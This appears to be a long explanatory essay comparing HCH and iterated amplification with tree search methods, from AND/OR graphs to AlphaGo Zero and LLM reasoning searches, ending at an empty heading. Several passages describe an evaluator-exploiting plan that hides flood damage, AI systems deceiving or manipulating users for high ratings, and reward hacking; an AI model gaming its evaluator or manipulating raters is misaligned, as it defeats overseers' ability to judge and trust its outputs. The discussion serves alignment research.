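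A practical version has to replace the perfect imitation with a model that learns. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a training procedure with a human expert, H, and a model, X, which starts out answering at random. In the paper's notation, Amplify^H(X) is the combined system of H and several copies of X.

Given a question Q, H first thinks of a useful subquestion, Q₁, and X answers it with A₁. H reads that answer before choosing Q₂, and they continue until X has answered a fixed number of subquestions, k. H then writes the final answer, A. The complete record is the transcript:

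(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

Suppose H is asked how many pineapples there are in Denmark, a question from Leike and colleagues' *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In the transcript, H could ask X for the country's population, the number of pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. If X answers six million people, two pineapples and two weeks, then Danes eat 12 million pineapples a year. Two weeks is one twenty-sixth of a year, so H divides 12 million by 26 and answers about 460,000.

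To use less human time, Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to predict the subquestions and final answers that H writes in these transcripts. H′ then takes H's place and works with X to answer many more questions. X learns to give the resulting answers directly. This distillation step runs alongside the others throughout training.

At first, X's replies are useless, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. Once X has learned to answer those, H can split slightly harder questions into parts that X can handle. X then learns to answer the harder questions too. Each amplified answer involves only one level of splitting, so the deeper levels of the HCH tree build up in X through training.

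If all goes well, the trained X behaves approximately like an enormous team of copies of H, although it may reach its answers in a completely different way. Hubinger notes that this kind of imitation would produce HCH itself only with infinite data, model size and training time.

### Where the standard for a good answer comes from

Amplify^H(X) has no external objective like the one in the Game of 24, where a program can check whether an expression equals 24. Training measures X's errors only by comparing X's answers with those of Amplify^H(X). If H forgot to ask how long pineapples stay in storage and answered 12 million, X would learn to answer 12 million too.

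How H splits a question and combines the answers to its parts determines what counts as a good answer. Christiano and colleagues use the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. These answers don't determine how much extra cost a more useful system would justify. H has to make that judgment when combining them, and X is supposed to learn such judgments along with the facts.

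Amplification can still involve comparing candidate answers. One of the paper's test tasks is to find the shortest route through a network, with a hand-written program in the role of H. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, the program asks X that same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are directly connected to x, the program asks how far each one is from y (the paper's listing apparently names the wrong point here) and keeps the closer one.

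This program runs a small search, and it also passes the question to X unchanged. This is useful because X may have learned a rough answer in earlier training, which the program can try to improve. But the program chooses between the candidates using distances that are also X's answers to subquestions, so it isn't ranking them against an external score.

A person in HCH could run a much larger search in the same way. Zhu says that HCH could play Go by exploring an exponentially large tree of moves. Christiano defined a variant called max-HCH, in which a reinforcement-learning system looks for the answer that a person would rate most highly after consulting max-HCH. Answers compete for a score in that variant, but the score is still a person's judgment, based partly on delegated answers.

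Barnes made a similar distinction when speaking to Filan about debate, a proposal in which two AI models argue in front of a human judge. A debate's game tree contains every response a debater could make at each point, while its argument tree contains the claims that support the main claim. Barnes considers the two trees related but slightly different. The table compares ordinary tree search with basic HCH, in which the person splits a question into parts.

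| | Tree search | HCH |
|---|---|---|
| What a node holds | The original problem and the thoughts on one path so far | One question, plus any subquestions and their answers |
| What a branch means | An alternative next step | A subquestion for a separate copy |
| What a node sees | Its own path, but usually not the rival paths | Its own question and the replies to its subquestions; in strong HCH, also anything it has a pointer to |
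| What returns | The chosen path or its final answer; in MCTS, also rewards that update the estimates | An answer, which goes to the copy who asked |
| Who decides | A program, using the evaluator's scores | The copy who asked the subquestions |

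## Choosing one branch versus needing every branch

The distinction between trying alternatives and solving parts long predates language models. Nilsson (1970), in *A Survey of the Literature on Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, treats state-space and problem-reduction methods as separate families. Tree of Thoughts is a state-space method, and HCH is a form of problem reduction.

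### States and subproblems in early AI

Nilsson's (2010) history of the field illustrates state-space search with the eight-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one empty cell until they reach a set arrangement. In his example, three different tiles could slide into the gap on the first move. A simple way to choose is to count how many tiles would be out of place after each move. The counts are three, five and five, so the program would continue from the arrangement with three. If that leads to the goal, the program doesn't need the other two moves.

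Problem reduction replaces a problem with simpler ones whose solutions together solve it. As UT Austin's *Problem Reduction Representations* explains, a program repeats this until it reaches problems it can solve immediately. In 1959, Herbert Gelernter presented a geometry program that worked this way. To prove two angles equal, it could try to prove that they were corresponding angles of congruent triangles. To prove the triangles congruent, it could show that two sides and the angle between them matched. It had to prove all three matches, because any two alone would not establish congruence.

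Gelernter's program also had an evaluator of sorts. It stored coordinates for a sample diagram and checked each subgoal against them before working on it. If a subgoal was false in the diagram, it couldn't be proved, so the program dropped it. Passing the check only made a subgoal worth attempting, because it might have been true in that diagram by coincidence.

The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described at the same 1959 conference, came closer to HCH. When it met a subproblem, it started another version of itself and waited for the result. In Nilsson's example, the goal is to get Sammy to school by car, but the battery is dead. A second version of the program solves the battery problem by calling a mechanic, and the original version then resumes its plan to drive Sammy to school. As with Hugh's copies, each version needs a simpler problem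 than the one before, or the process may never end. But GPS chose from a set of operators it already had, whereas HCH relies on a person's judgment about how to split a question and interpret the replies.

Many problems need both kinds of branch. *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (Slagle, 1961) describes a program called SAINT. Suppose such a program has to find ∫(x eˣ + cos x) dx. It needs both ∫x eˣ dx and ∫cos x dx, because the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. It can try integration by parts on ∫x eˣ dx in two ways, and only one has to work. Differentiating x and integrating eˣ leaves ∫eˣ dx, which is easy. Differentiating eˣ and integrating x leaves an integral containing x²eˣ, which is harder than the original. Adding the results for ∫x eˣ dx and ∫cos x dx gives x eˣ − eˣ + sin x, plus a constant.

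SAINT needed little search. According to MIT course slides (2019), it averaged 5.3 subgoals and 1.25 unused subgoals per problem across 84 problems, in trees about three levels deep. On average, only about one rule applied to each expression. The slides call this an "inconvenient truth", since it undercuts the idea that SAINT succeeded by trying enough alternatives. It seems to have succeeded mostly because it had the right rules.

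### Both kinds of branch in one graph

An AND/OR graph represents both alternatives and parts. In *On AO\*, Proof Number Search and Minimax Search*, Gao (2021) gives each node only one kind of branch, so an OR node leads to alternatives and an AND node leads to required parts. If a problem has several possible decompositions, an OR node can represent the choice between them, with an AND node below it for each decomposition.

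In Gao's example, solving A requires solving B or C. Solving B requires both D and E, while solving C requires E or F. If E is solvable, then so are C and A, and there is no need to check D or F. If E and F are both unsolvable, then B and C are too, so A is unsolvable whether or not D can be solved.

The solution to an AND/OR graph usually branches, because it has to include every part of each AND node it uses. Kowalski, in *And-or Graphs, Theorem-proving Graphs and Bi-directional Search*, treats path-finding as the special case where each inference step has at most one premise, so a solution is a single path. Sharon's formal version of Tree of Thoughts fits this description, since each new state is one earlier state plus one thought. Kowalski also gives an example of the opposite extreme, a procedure that splits a set of objects into smaller sets and allows only one way to split each. It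 has AND branches but no OR branches, like an HCH tree in which nobody tries a second approach.

Two difficulties with HCH also come up in work on AND/OR graphs. Gao excludes cycles from these graphs because they would be circular reasoning, as when Hugh judged a witness's honesty by her story and her story by her honesty. Kowalski points out that the same subproblem can appear many times in a tree but needs only one node in a graph. Basic HCH is a tree, so its copies may prove the same lemma repeatedly.

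Games have AND branches too. A player needs only one winning move, but that move has to win against every reply the opponent could make, so OR and AND nodes alternate down the tree. These AND branches differ from HCH subquestions because each one determines whether the player wins against a particular reply, and nobody has to assemble the results into a longer answer.

How a problem divides into alternatives and parts also depends on how it is represented. *State-space problem-reduction, and theorem proving* argues that state-space and problem-reduction representations are related in both directions. For instance, a program could treat the list of unsolved subproblems as its state. In Gao's example, it would start with {A}, which it could replace with {B} or {C}, and it could then replace {B} with {D, E}. The search would have only OR branches and would succeed when the list was empty, but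 emptying {D, E} would still mean solving both D and E. This version loses delegation, because whoever works on the state sees all the parts at once.

The two kinds of branch call for different search methods. A* searches OR graphs, and its counterpart AO* handles both AND and OR branches. If two branches will take 4 and 7 units of effort, and the edges themselves add none, AO* assigns 4 to an OR node above them, because it can take the easier branch, and 11 to an AND node, which needs both.

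The best order for trying branches also differs. UT Austin's *Search of an AND/OR Graph* advises trying the branch most likely to succeed first at an OR node, and the branch most likely to fail first at an AND node. Suppose one branch has an 80% chance of success and the other 20%. At an OR node, starting with the likelier branch takes 1.2 attempts on average, while starting with the other takes 1.8. At an AND node, starting with the less likely branch takes 1.2 and starting with the other takes 1.8, because an early failure makes the remaining work unnecessary. Geiger and Barnett's *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches* gives an algorithm for finding the best order when branches also take different amounts of work.

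### The chance of one success and the chance of five

The probabilities in the rest of this section are made up for illustration. Let p be the chance that a single branch gives a right answer, and let k be the number of branches. We assume for now that the branches succeed or fail independently.

One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is right is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If the branches are required parts, all of them have to be right, and the chance of that is pᵏ. With p = 0.8, the two quickly move apart:

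| Branches (k) | At least one right | All right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |
| 25 | Almost 1 | 0.004 |

The last row corresponds to a question with five parts, each of which has five parts of its own. Even if every copy combined the replies perfectly, the top answer would depend on all 25 of the lowest-level answers being right.

Engineers use the same arithmetic for physical systems. ReliaSoft's *System Analysis Reference* has an example in which two rigid members hold a load, and the system fails only if both members fail. If each had a 20% chance of failing, the system would fail 4% of the time. A system that needed both members would fail 36% of the time.

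Errors also compound along a single path in tree search. If each step of a five-step argument has an 80% chance of being right, the whole argument is sound only 33% of the time. Tree search reduces this risk by trying alternatives at each step. HCH lacks this protection unless the person asks for second opinions.

### Finding the right answer among several

The table's middle column gives the chance that at least one attempt is right, but search also has to identify a right answer. If a model answers a hard question correctly 20% of the time, five attempts will include a right answer 67% of the time, since 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. But if the program picks one of the five at random, it will be right only 20% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

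Now suppose an evaluator picks one of the five finished answers, and it picks a right one 60% of the time when there is one. The final answer is then right 0.67 × 0.6 = 40% of the time. Picking at random would find a right answer in about 30% of the cases where there is one (0.2 ÷ 0.67), so an evaluator that does worse than that is worse than using none.

More attempts don't remove this limit. With twenty attempts, a right answer is present 99% of the time, but if the evaluator finds it in only 60% of those cases, the search succeeds 59% of the time. The evaluator's success rate might also drop with more attempts, because it has more wrong answers to reject and one of them may be unusually convincing.

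The evaluator doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 20% of all answers are right, then 18% of all answers are right and accepted (0.2 × 0.9), while 24% are wrong and accepted (0.8 × 0.3). An accepted answer is therefore right 43% of the time. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a personal note published online, states the general condition that a check has to accept right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If it accepts both at the same rate, an accepted answer is still right only 20% of the time.

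Voting is an alternative to scoring, but it can also go wrong. If three copies each get a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, a perfectly counted majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If whatever combines the votes reports the opposite of the majority 5% of the time, the error rate rises to 14.4%, still better than one copy. If it does so 20% of the time, the error rate is 26%, worse than asking one copy. Schulman (2003) discusses this problem for electronic circuits, where John von Neumann noticed that three-way voting can't make a computation reliable if the voting component errs a sixth of the time or more. Software can count identical numbers almost without error, but deciding whether three paragraphs of advice agree is harder.

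### Making the parts easier than the whole

The figure of 0.33 for five parts can also mislead, because it assumes the same 80% chance of success for each part as for the whole question, and nobody would split a question into parts as hard as the original. Suppose someone answers a difficult question correctly 30% of the time, but can split it into five parts and get each one right 95% of the time. If the merge, the step that combines the five answers, also goes right 95% of the time, the final answer is right with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

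However, the parts have to be much easier than the whole question. If the five parts and the merge each succeeded 80% of the time, the result would be right only 26% of the time, which is worse than answering directly. Each would have to succeed about 82% of the time to break even.

The more a question is split, the more reliable each step must be. Suppose each of the five parts is split into five more, and each answer and merge is still right 95% of the time. There are now 25 small answers, five merges and a final merge, so the chance that all 31 are right is 0.95³¹, or about 20%, which is lower than the 30% for answering the original question directly. If someone can already answer a part with 95% reliability, splitting it again is worthwhile only if its own five parts and merge are each more than 99.1% reliable, because 0.991⁶ is about 0.95. A deep tree can therefore be reliable only if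 the questions near the bottom are very easy.

The merge's success rate also has to allow for mistakes in choosing the parts, such as forgetting to ask how long pineapples stay in storage. Better answers to the other questions won't fix that omission.

But pᵏ is too pessimistic for many practical questions. It applies only when one wrong part ruins the whole answer, as one false lemma ruins a proof. If Hugh is deciding whether to build a flood barrier, a cost estimate that is 5% too high probably won't change the decision.

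### Retrying each part

Some real systems combine search and decomposition. Suppose a question has five parts, each attempt at a part is right 80% of the time, and a perfect evaluator picks a right answer whenever one is available. With three attempts per part, the chance of getting a given part right is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, and the chance of getting all five right is 0.992⁵, or about 96%. With one attempt per part, the chance of getting all five right is about 33%.

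The same fifteen attempts would help less if someone used them to answer all five parts three times and then picked the best complete set. The chance that at least one set is entirely right is only 70% (1 − 0.67³), because one wrong answer makes a whole set wrong, even if another set has the right answer to that part.

A drawback of retrying parts is that someone has to evaluate each one. If the evaluator finds an available right answer 90% of the time instead of always, the 96% falls to 57%. On a task with an external objective, it may be possible to check the final answer but not the intermediate ones. Retrying the whole task could then be better, despite the arithmetic above.

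### When mistakes are shared

It is optimistic to assume that attempts fail independently when they all come from one model, or when all the copies are the same person. The Wikipedia article *Redundancy (engineering)* describes aircraft controls with three copies of a component. Engineers calculate a tiny probability that all three will fail together, but they assume that the failures are independent, and other risks such as human error are often larger.

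Suppose a model has a blind spot covering 10% of questions, where every attempt fails. On the remaining questions, each attempt is right 89% of the time, which keeps the average at 80%. Five attempts now include a right answer 90% of the time instead of 99.97%, and fifty attempts would hardly change this.

Shared mistakes can also make a vote choose the wrong answer. If 20% of attempts give the right answer and the others are scattered among hundreds of different wrong ones, the right answer will usually be the most common in a large sample. But if 30% of attempts make the same mistake, a larger sample makes that mistake more likely to win. Shared mistakes also weaken repeated checks. In the earlier example, an accepted answer was right 43% of the time. A second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would raise this to 69%, but one that made exactly the same mistakes would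 leave it at 43%.

When every part of a question is required, a shared blind spot can raise or lower the chance that all the parts are right. If it affects all five parts together and average accuracy stays at 80%, that chance rises from 33% to about 50%, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer questions. If the blind spot adds to the ordinary errors, so that each part is right only 80% of the time even outside it, the chance falls to 29%.

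Blind spots do more damage when decomposition relies on retries. Suppose each part has its own 10% chance of falling in a blind spot, and the average success rate per attempt is still 80%. All three attempts at an affected part fail, so the overall success rate in the nested example drops from 96% to 59%, even with a perfect evaluator.

The formula pᵏ also leaves out the chance that the person combining the answers notices an error. One copy might tell Hugh that the river floods about once in fifty years, while another mentions four floods in the last decade. Hugh may not know which reply to believe, but he can ask again. Suppose he notices half of the wrong replies, never doubts a right one, and asks once more whenever he is suspicious. Each part is then right 88% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8), and all five are right 53% of the time instead of 33%.

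This works less well if Hugh himself would make the mistake. If all his copies rely on the same outdated idea of where the river floods, their replies will agree, and he will have no reason to ask again.

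## Why Monte Carlo tree search has been called a form of amplification

The best reason for linking tree search to HCH is how the AI company DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero. In October 2017, Christiano pointed out that its training alternated between the same two steps as iterated amplification. First, a slow procedure called a neural network many times to choose better moves than the network could choose alone. The network then learned to predict those choices. The two loops have the same form, but they get their standard for "better" from different sources, and providing that standard is the problem amplification is meant to solve.

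### The broad definition

In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2016) uses "amplification" broadly to mean any procedure that turns a weak policy into a better one. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, so a Go network and a question-answering model both count. The definition doesn't require subquestions. For example, in one of the post's simplest schemes, one copy of a system writes a hint for another copy, which then responds to the original input.

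In the post's main example, a person amplifies a weak system by delegating subquestions to it. The system doesn't know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, so the person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each dissolves in a litre of water. The system answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. MCTS also fits the definition of amplification, but it uses its calls to explore alternative continuations of a single game rather than to answer subquestions.

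The post defines one policy as at least as good as another if we would be at least as happy with it in any situation likely to arise. In Go, being happy with a policy can simply mean that it wins, but most real decisions have no such test.

### The loop in AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes a single network that takes a board position and outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the current player's chance of winning.

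Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation moves down the tree by a rule much like UCT, but with a larger bonus for moves that p favours. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program uses v to update its estimates for the moves that led there. The program then calculates π, the search's move probabilities, from the share of simulations that went through each available move, and uses π to choose its move. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for positions where the player to move went on to win and −1 for the others.

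Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the available moves a, θ stands for the network's weights, and c is a small constant. The first term pulls v towards the actual result, and the second pulls p towards the search's choices. If p gave a move 10% and the search gave it 60%, the update raises p for that move. The third term discourages large weights. The next search starts from these improved guesses and finds better moves still.

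Search made the program much stronger. After 40 days of training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its top-ranked move without searching, and 5,185 with search. A 200-point gap corresponds to winning 75% of games, so at a gap of more than 2,000 points, the network alone would almost never win against the version with search.

| Part of the loop | AlphaGo Zero | Amplification by delegation |
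|---|---|---|
| Fast model | Network that outputs p and v | Question-answering model X |
| At the start | Random play | Random answers |
| Slow procedure | 1,600 simulations of MCTS | H asks X subquestions and combines the answers |
| What the fast model learns to predict | The search's move probabilities and the winner | The final answer from H and X together |
| In use after training | The network with search | X alone |
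| Outside standard | The rules of Go | None |

The two loops are also alike in what they converge to. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes training as converging towards a fixed point of MCTS, where search would no longer change the network's choices. *Capability amplification* argues that repeated amplification converges, under some assumptions, to a policy very similar to HCH.

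In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed almost the same loop for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. They called it Expert Iteration. The search is the expert, and the network is an apprentice that learns to imitate the search and then guides the next one.

Their experiments tested both distillation and amplification. For distillation, they trained a network to imitate a plain MCTS that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the MCTS it had learned from. For amplification, they used the network to guide a new search, which won 97% of its games against plain MCTS. Consulting the network halved the speed of the search, but doubling the number of simulations in plain MCTS gave a win rate of only 56%, so most of the improvement came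 from what the network had learned.

Training the apprentice on how the search divided its simulations, instead of only on the move it chose, also helped. If the search runs 5,000 simulations on one move and 4,800 on another, the apprentice learns that the two are about equally good. A network trained this way was no better at predicting the search's chosen move, but it was about 50 Elo points stronger.

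One reader later criticised two details of Christiano's account of AlphaGo Zero, and the paper largely supports the criticism. Christiano writes that p and v are trained with supervised learning, then introduces the search with the words "Once we have these two functions". This sounds as if the network learns before the search begins, which is closer to how an earlier version, AlphaGo Fan, worked. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and used search throughout training. "Supervised learning" fairly describes each update, which fits the network to known targets, but Silver and colleagues call the whole method reinforcement learning, and it used no human games.

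Christiano also describes the amplification step as MCTS plus a rollout (a quick playout) to see who wins. AlphaGo Zero's search has no rollouts. It normally evaluates a new position with the network's value estimate, v, and uses the game's rules to score only simulations that reach the end of a game. Neither mistake undermines the comparison between the loops. Without rollouts, however, the network learns who won mainly from finished training games, and most of the search relies on the network's own estimates.

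### Searching hard with a flawed score

Christiano limits the comparison in his post, writing that using MCTS to achieve a simple goal in the real world "wouldn't preserve alignment". He doesn't explain why. When a commenter asked how he knew, another commenter, Ofer, answered that MCTS maximises whatever utility function it has (a numerical measure of how good an outcome is), and that optimising an imperfect one strongly enough will not preserve alignment.

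Suppose a program chooses a town's flood plan by generating candidates and keeping the one that an evaluator scores highest. Out of every 1,000 plans it could generate, 999 are ordinary. The evaluator scores these correctly, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 9. The other plan is worthless, but the evaluator gives it a 10 because it moves the damage to places where nobody records it.

If the program generates one plan, its true value is 4.5 on average. With ten plans, the average value of the winner rises to 8.1. With 1,000 plans it falls to 3.3, because there is a 63% chance that at least one is the worthless kind, which the program always picks. With 5,000, the program picks a worthless plan more than 99% of the time. The evaluator is right about 99.9% of plans, which is accurate enough to help a small search, but a large search usually selects a plan the evaluator has misjudged.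 MCTS could find such plans sooner than random sampling does, because it concentrates on whatever has scored well so far.

*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that when a search uses approximate action values, its new policy can be better by those values but worse in reality. If the search uses the exact value of every action, the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state.

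In a more realistic example from Christiano and colleagues, user satisfaction is easy to measure and usually goes along with long-term benefit to society, but a system trained to maximise it might deceive users or manipulate them into giving high ratings. They connect this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Christiano suggests letting a policy "think longer" as an alternative to MCTS. He argues that if the policy starts out close enough to aligned, more thinking may make it both smarter and more aligned. Splitting a question into parts is one way to think longer. But delegation doesn't remove the danger by itself, because Hugh could ask his copies to generate thousands of flood plans and then adopt whichever one another copy rated highest.

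### What corrects the network in Go

A Go program can have the same kind of flaw, although it is easy to miss. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, argues that people tend to judge Go programs only by whether they win, which conflates alignment with capability. A program that is best described as trying to win but loses to moderately skilled players is aligned but not very capable. A program would be capable but badly aligned if its network rated positions more or less arbitrarily and MCTS made it very good at reaching the highly rated ones, whether or not they led to a win.

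AlphaGo Zero can do this on a small scale. If v rates a type of losing position too highly, the search steers towards it. But the program then plays those games to the end and loses many of them, and training lowers v to match. In the flood example, nobody records the damage, so there is no evidence to correct the mistake.

DeepMind also used game results to decide which network to keep. Each new version played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them.

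Amplification has no equivalent of these results. Christiano and colleagues say their method differs from Expert Iteration mainly in lacking an external objective. Charlie Steiner made a similar point in the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, writing that someone eventually wins each game of Go, which "keeps p from departing reality entirely". Steiner had mistaken amplification's tree for a search tree, but this point didn't depend on the mistake. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

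Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked whether amplification is also grounded, since H must at some point answer without help. Steiner agreed that this is true when collecting training data, but replied that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random. A set of bad answers to subquestions provides no such signal. H's unaided answers can ground the easiest questions, but on harder ones H depends on what X has already learned.

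Training may be unstable because X learns from answers it helps to produce. To generate these answers, Christiano and colleagues used a running average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one, and early tests suggested that this made training more stable.

AlexMennen thinks that amplification could correct itself the way AlphaGo Zero does, with a human overseer in place of the game results. On this view, search makes the Go program more capable and better aligned, while retraining the network loses some of each because the network only approximates the search. Training works because the gains outweigh the losses. Distillation in Christiano's scheme could therefore be imperfect, as long as the next round of amplification could fix any alignment problem it caused.

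This is a useful standard, but AlphaGo Zero's success is weak evidence that a human overseer can meet it. A game of Go has a clear result even if no one understands why the program lost, but an overseer has to notice that an answer is wrong, often with the help of the same model that produced it. Ofer considered safe distillation the hardest part of the approach.

### When a language model scores its own steps

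Many tree searches over reasoning steps have no external objective while they run. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes methods in which the language model itself estimates the reward without special training, much as the model votes on its own passages in Tree of Thoughts. If the lack of an external objective separates amplification from Expert Iteration, these searches might seem to belong with HCH.

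Tree search becomes more like HCH when a prompted model evaluates the steps. The prompt and the model's training together determine the goal of the search. The prompt might ask for the most coherent passage, and the model applies what it has learned about coherence, mostly from human writing and ratings. HCH also relies on a person's judgment, or on a model of it. The two methods can share a weakness too. If the model prefers confident prose to accurate prose, for example, nothing in the search will correct that preference.

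But the search still turns that judgment into a score and picks the highest-scoring candidate. The more candidates it generates, the more likely it is to find one that the model overrates. In HCH, when Hugh asks what a flood barrier would cost, he normally gets one reply, which he can question or ignore. Asking about more aspects of the problem gives him more information without selecting for answers that exploit his mistakes. He would lose this advantage if he generated many answers to each question and kept the most persuasive.

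A bigger tree doesn't improve the evaluator. If a search produces 1,000 flood policies, the model judges each one with the same ability it had at the start. In HCH, delegated answers inform the final judgment, so the human can assess a policy that he couldn't have assessed alone. A search could gain some of this benefit if its evaluator asked subquestions about costs and flood levels before giving a score, but that would add delegation to the search.

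Some searches also depend on known answers because their developers used them to train the evaluator before the search ran. The survey describes "outcome value models", which learn to judge unfinished reasoning solely from whether the final outcome was right. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) highlights a system called AlphaMath, which generates its own step-by-step training signals without annotations from people or stronger models. A system that doesn't need anyone to label each step can still rely on an answer key for the final result.

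### Training language models on search results

Researchers now train language models in loops modelled on AlphaGo Zero. In a common version, the model works through problems using MCTS, and developers then train it on the resulting reasoning. They often pair a better step with a worse one and train the model to prefer the better one. The search is amplification in the broad sense, and the training that follows is distillation.

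*TreeRL* (2025) cites evidence that training on a fixed collection of search results can lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. It can also cause distribution shift, where the model later encounters situations unlike those in its training data. One proposed remedy is to run the search during reinforcement learning, so that the examples come from the current model.

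*OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Its program looks for points in an existing attempt where a new continuation seems likely to do better, then has the current model write new endings from there. Because the endings share a beginning, adding them up without weighting would give too much influence to the parts of the tree with the most branches. In one test with 15 extra endings, doing so raised the measured bias in the training signal from about 0.13 to 0.49, while weighting the branches kept it near 0.13. However, choosing where to branch after seeing the results also introduces some bias.

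The improvement over PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, was small. Across four language models, average accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points for the same number of attempts in training. Lu and colleagues tested the trained models without search, so the gain came from what the models had learned. But they had learned it from a search aimed at correct answers, and Christiano's method is supposed to work without one.

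In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) separate the search from the language model entirely. They train game-playing networks in the style of MuZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, run 50 MCTS simulations at each selected position, and turn the search records into written reasoning. This reasoning might compare the chosen move with one alternative and describe the opponent's likely reply. A program replays every record under the rules of the game and discards any that it can't reproduce. The language model also learns to answer questions about the board, such as which moves are legal.

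Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, was trained only on these game records, yet its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. Its win rate on games left out of training rose from 15% to 45%. The gain in mathematics varied by model. These results suggest that a language model can learn skills from distilled search that are useful well beyond the original games. But the distillation runs in only one direction, because the improved language model never guides another search. The game-playing networks also learned from an external objective throughout.

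## Systems that combine search with decomposition

A system's branches may be alternative steps or parts of a task, and you can't tell from its name which they are. In its main experiments, Graph of Thoughts splits a task into parts and merges the results, although its name makes it sound like an extension of Tree of Thoughts. On mathematics problems, RAP generates subquestions but uses them as moves in a search. Theorem provers and recent agent systems combine the two kinds of branch in other ways.

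### Graph of Thoughts

Besta, Blach and colleagues (2023), in *Graph of Thoughts*, present their method as a generalisation of chains and trees in which a thought can have several parents. The model can therefore combine several pieces of text into one. The user writes a plan in advance that lists every operation and its order, and a program carries it out. For a list of 32 digits, the plan has four steps:

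1. Split the list into two halves of 16 digits.
2. Sort each half five times and keep the best attempt.
3. Merge the sorted halves ten times and keep the best attempt.
4. Ask the model to repair the merged list ten times and keep the best attempt.

The two halves are AND branches because the final list needs both. The repeated attempts at each step are OR branches. Besta and colleagues note in passing in their later survey that a thought in the Game of 24 is a partial or complete solution to the original question, whereas in Graph of Thoughts it may be the solution to a subtask.

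In the 2023 paper's example run, one of the five attempts at each half was correct. All ten merges contained mistakes, and the best was missing a single 1. Nine of the ten repairs were also wrong, one of them with ten errors. The program kept the one correct repair, which a random choice would have picked one time in ten.

Selection works so well here because the score is exact. The score is the number of neighbouring pairs that are out of order plus, for each digit, the difference between how many times it appears in the input and in the output. If the input is 3, 1, 3, 2 and the output is 1, 2, 3, every pair is in order but a 3 is missing, so the score is 1. Only a correct list scores 0, so a few lines of code can check whether an answer is right without having the right answer in advance.

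Two other tasks use similar plans. To find which numbers two sets share, the program splits the second set, has the model compare each piece with the whole first set, and joins the results. To count how often a text mentions each country, it splits the text into passages and combines the counts. The scores for these tasks measure how far an answer is from the correct result. A fourth task, combining several non-disclosure agreements into one, has no correct result, so the model rates each draft for repetition and for how much information it keeps.

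Besta and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare Graph of Thoughts with two versions of Tree of Thoughts, one with more branches and one with more levels. They ran 100 inputs per task, or 50 for the agreements, and set up the methods to cost roughly the same. In sorting, Graph of Thoughts had a lower median number of errors than the version with more levels. The difference was negligible for 32 digits, about 61% for 64 and about 69% for 128. The version with more branches generally did somewhat better than the one with more levels but cost more. At 128 digits, Graph of Thoughts had about 62% fewer errors than the version with more branches and cost over 31% less.

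Tree of Thoughts also generates several attempts and keeps the best, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the widening gap. Besta and colleagues attribute the gap to decomposition, and the results fit that explanation. A longer list is harder to sort all at once, but the plan can keep the pieces short. At 32 digits, the model did almost as well without a split, as one would expect if splitting helps only when the parts are much easier than the whole. Besta and colleagues also report that combining results is usually easier than solving a large task from scratch, although merging was the least reliable step in the printed run.

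This is good evidence that decomposition can help, but the procedure is still far from HCH. Hugh decides what to ask after reading a question, and he can change course after the first reply. In the sorting experiment, a person chose one split for every list of a given length, and a call that received 16 digits couldn't divide them further. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a model can find a good split, which is much of the difficulty in a question about flood policy. It also had an exact score for every part, whereas the case for HCH depends on questions without one.

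Besta and colleagues also propose a measure that partly captures the difference between search and decomposition. The "volume" of a thought is the number of earlier thoughts that could have influenced it. In a tree of 1,024 thoughts with two branches at each, a thought at the bottom has a volume of about ten, because only the thoughts on its own path feed into it. If all the branches merge again at the end, as in an idealised Graph of Thoughts, nearly all the earlier thoughts can influence the final one. But volume measures only possible influence, and in the sorting plan, four of the five attempts at each half contribute nothing to the final list.

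### Subquestions as moves in a search

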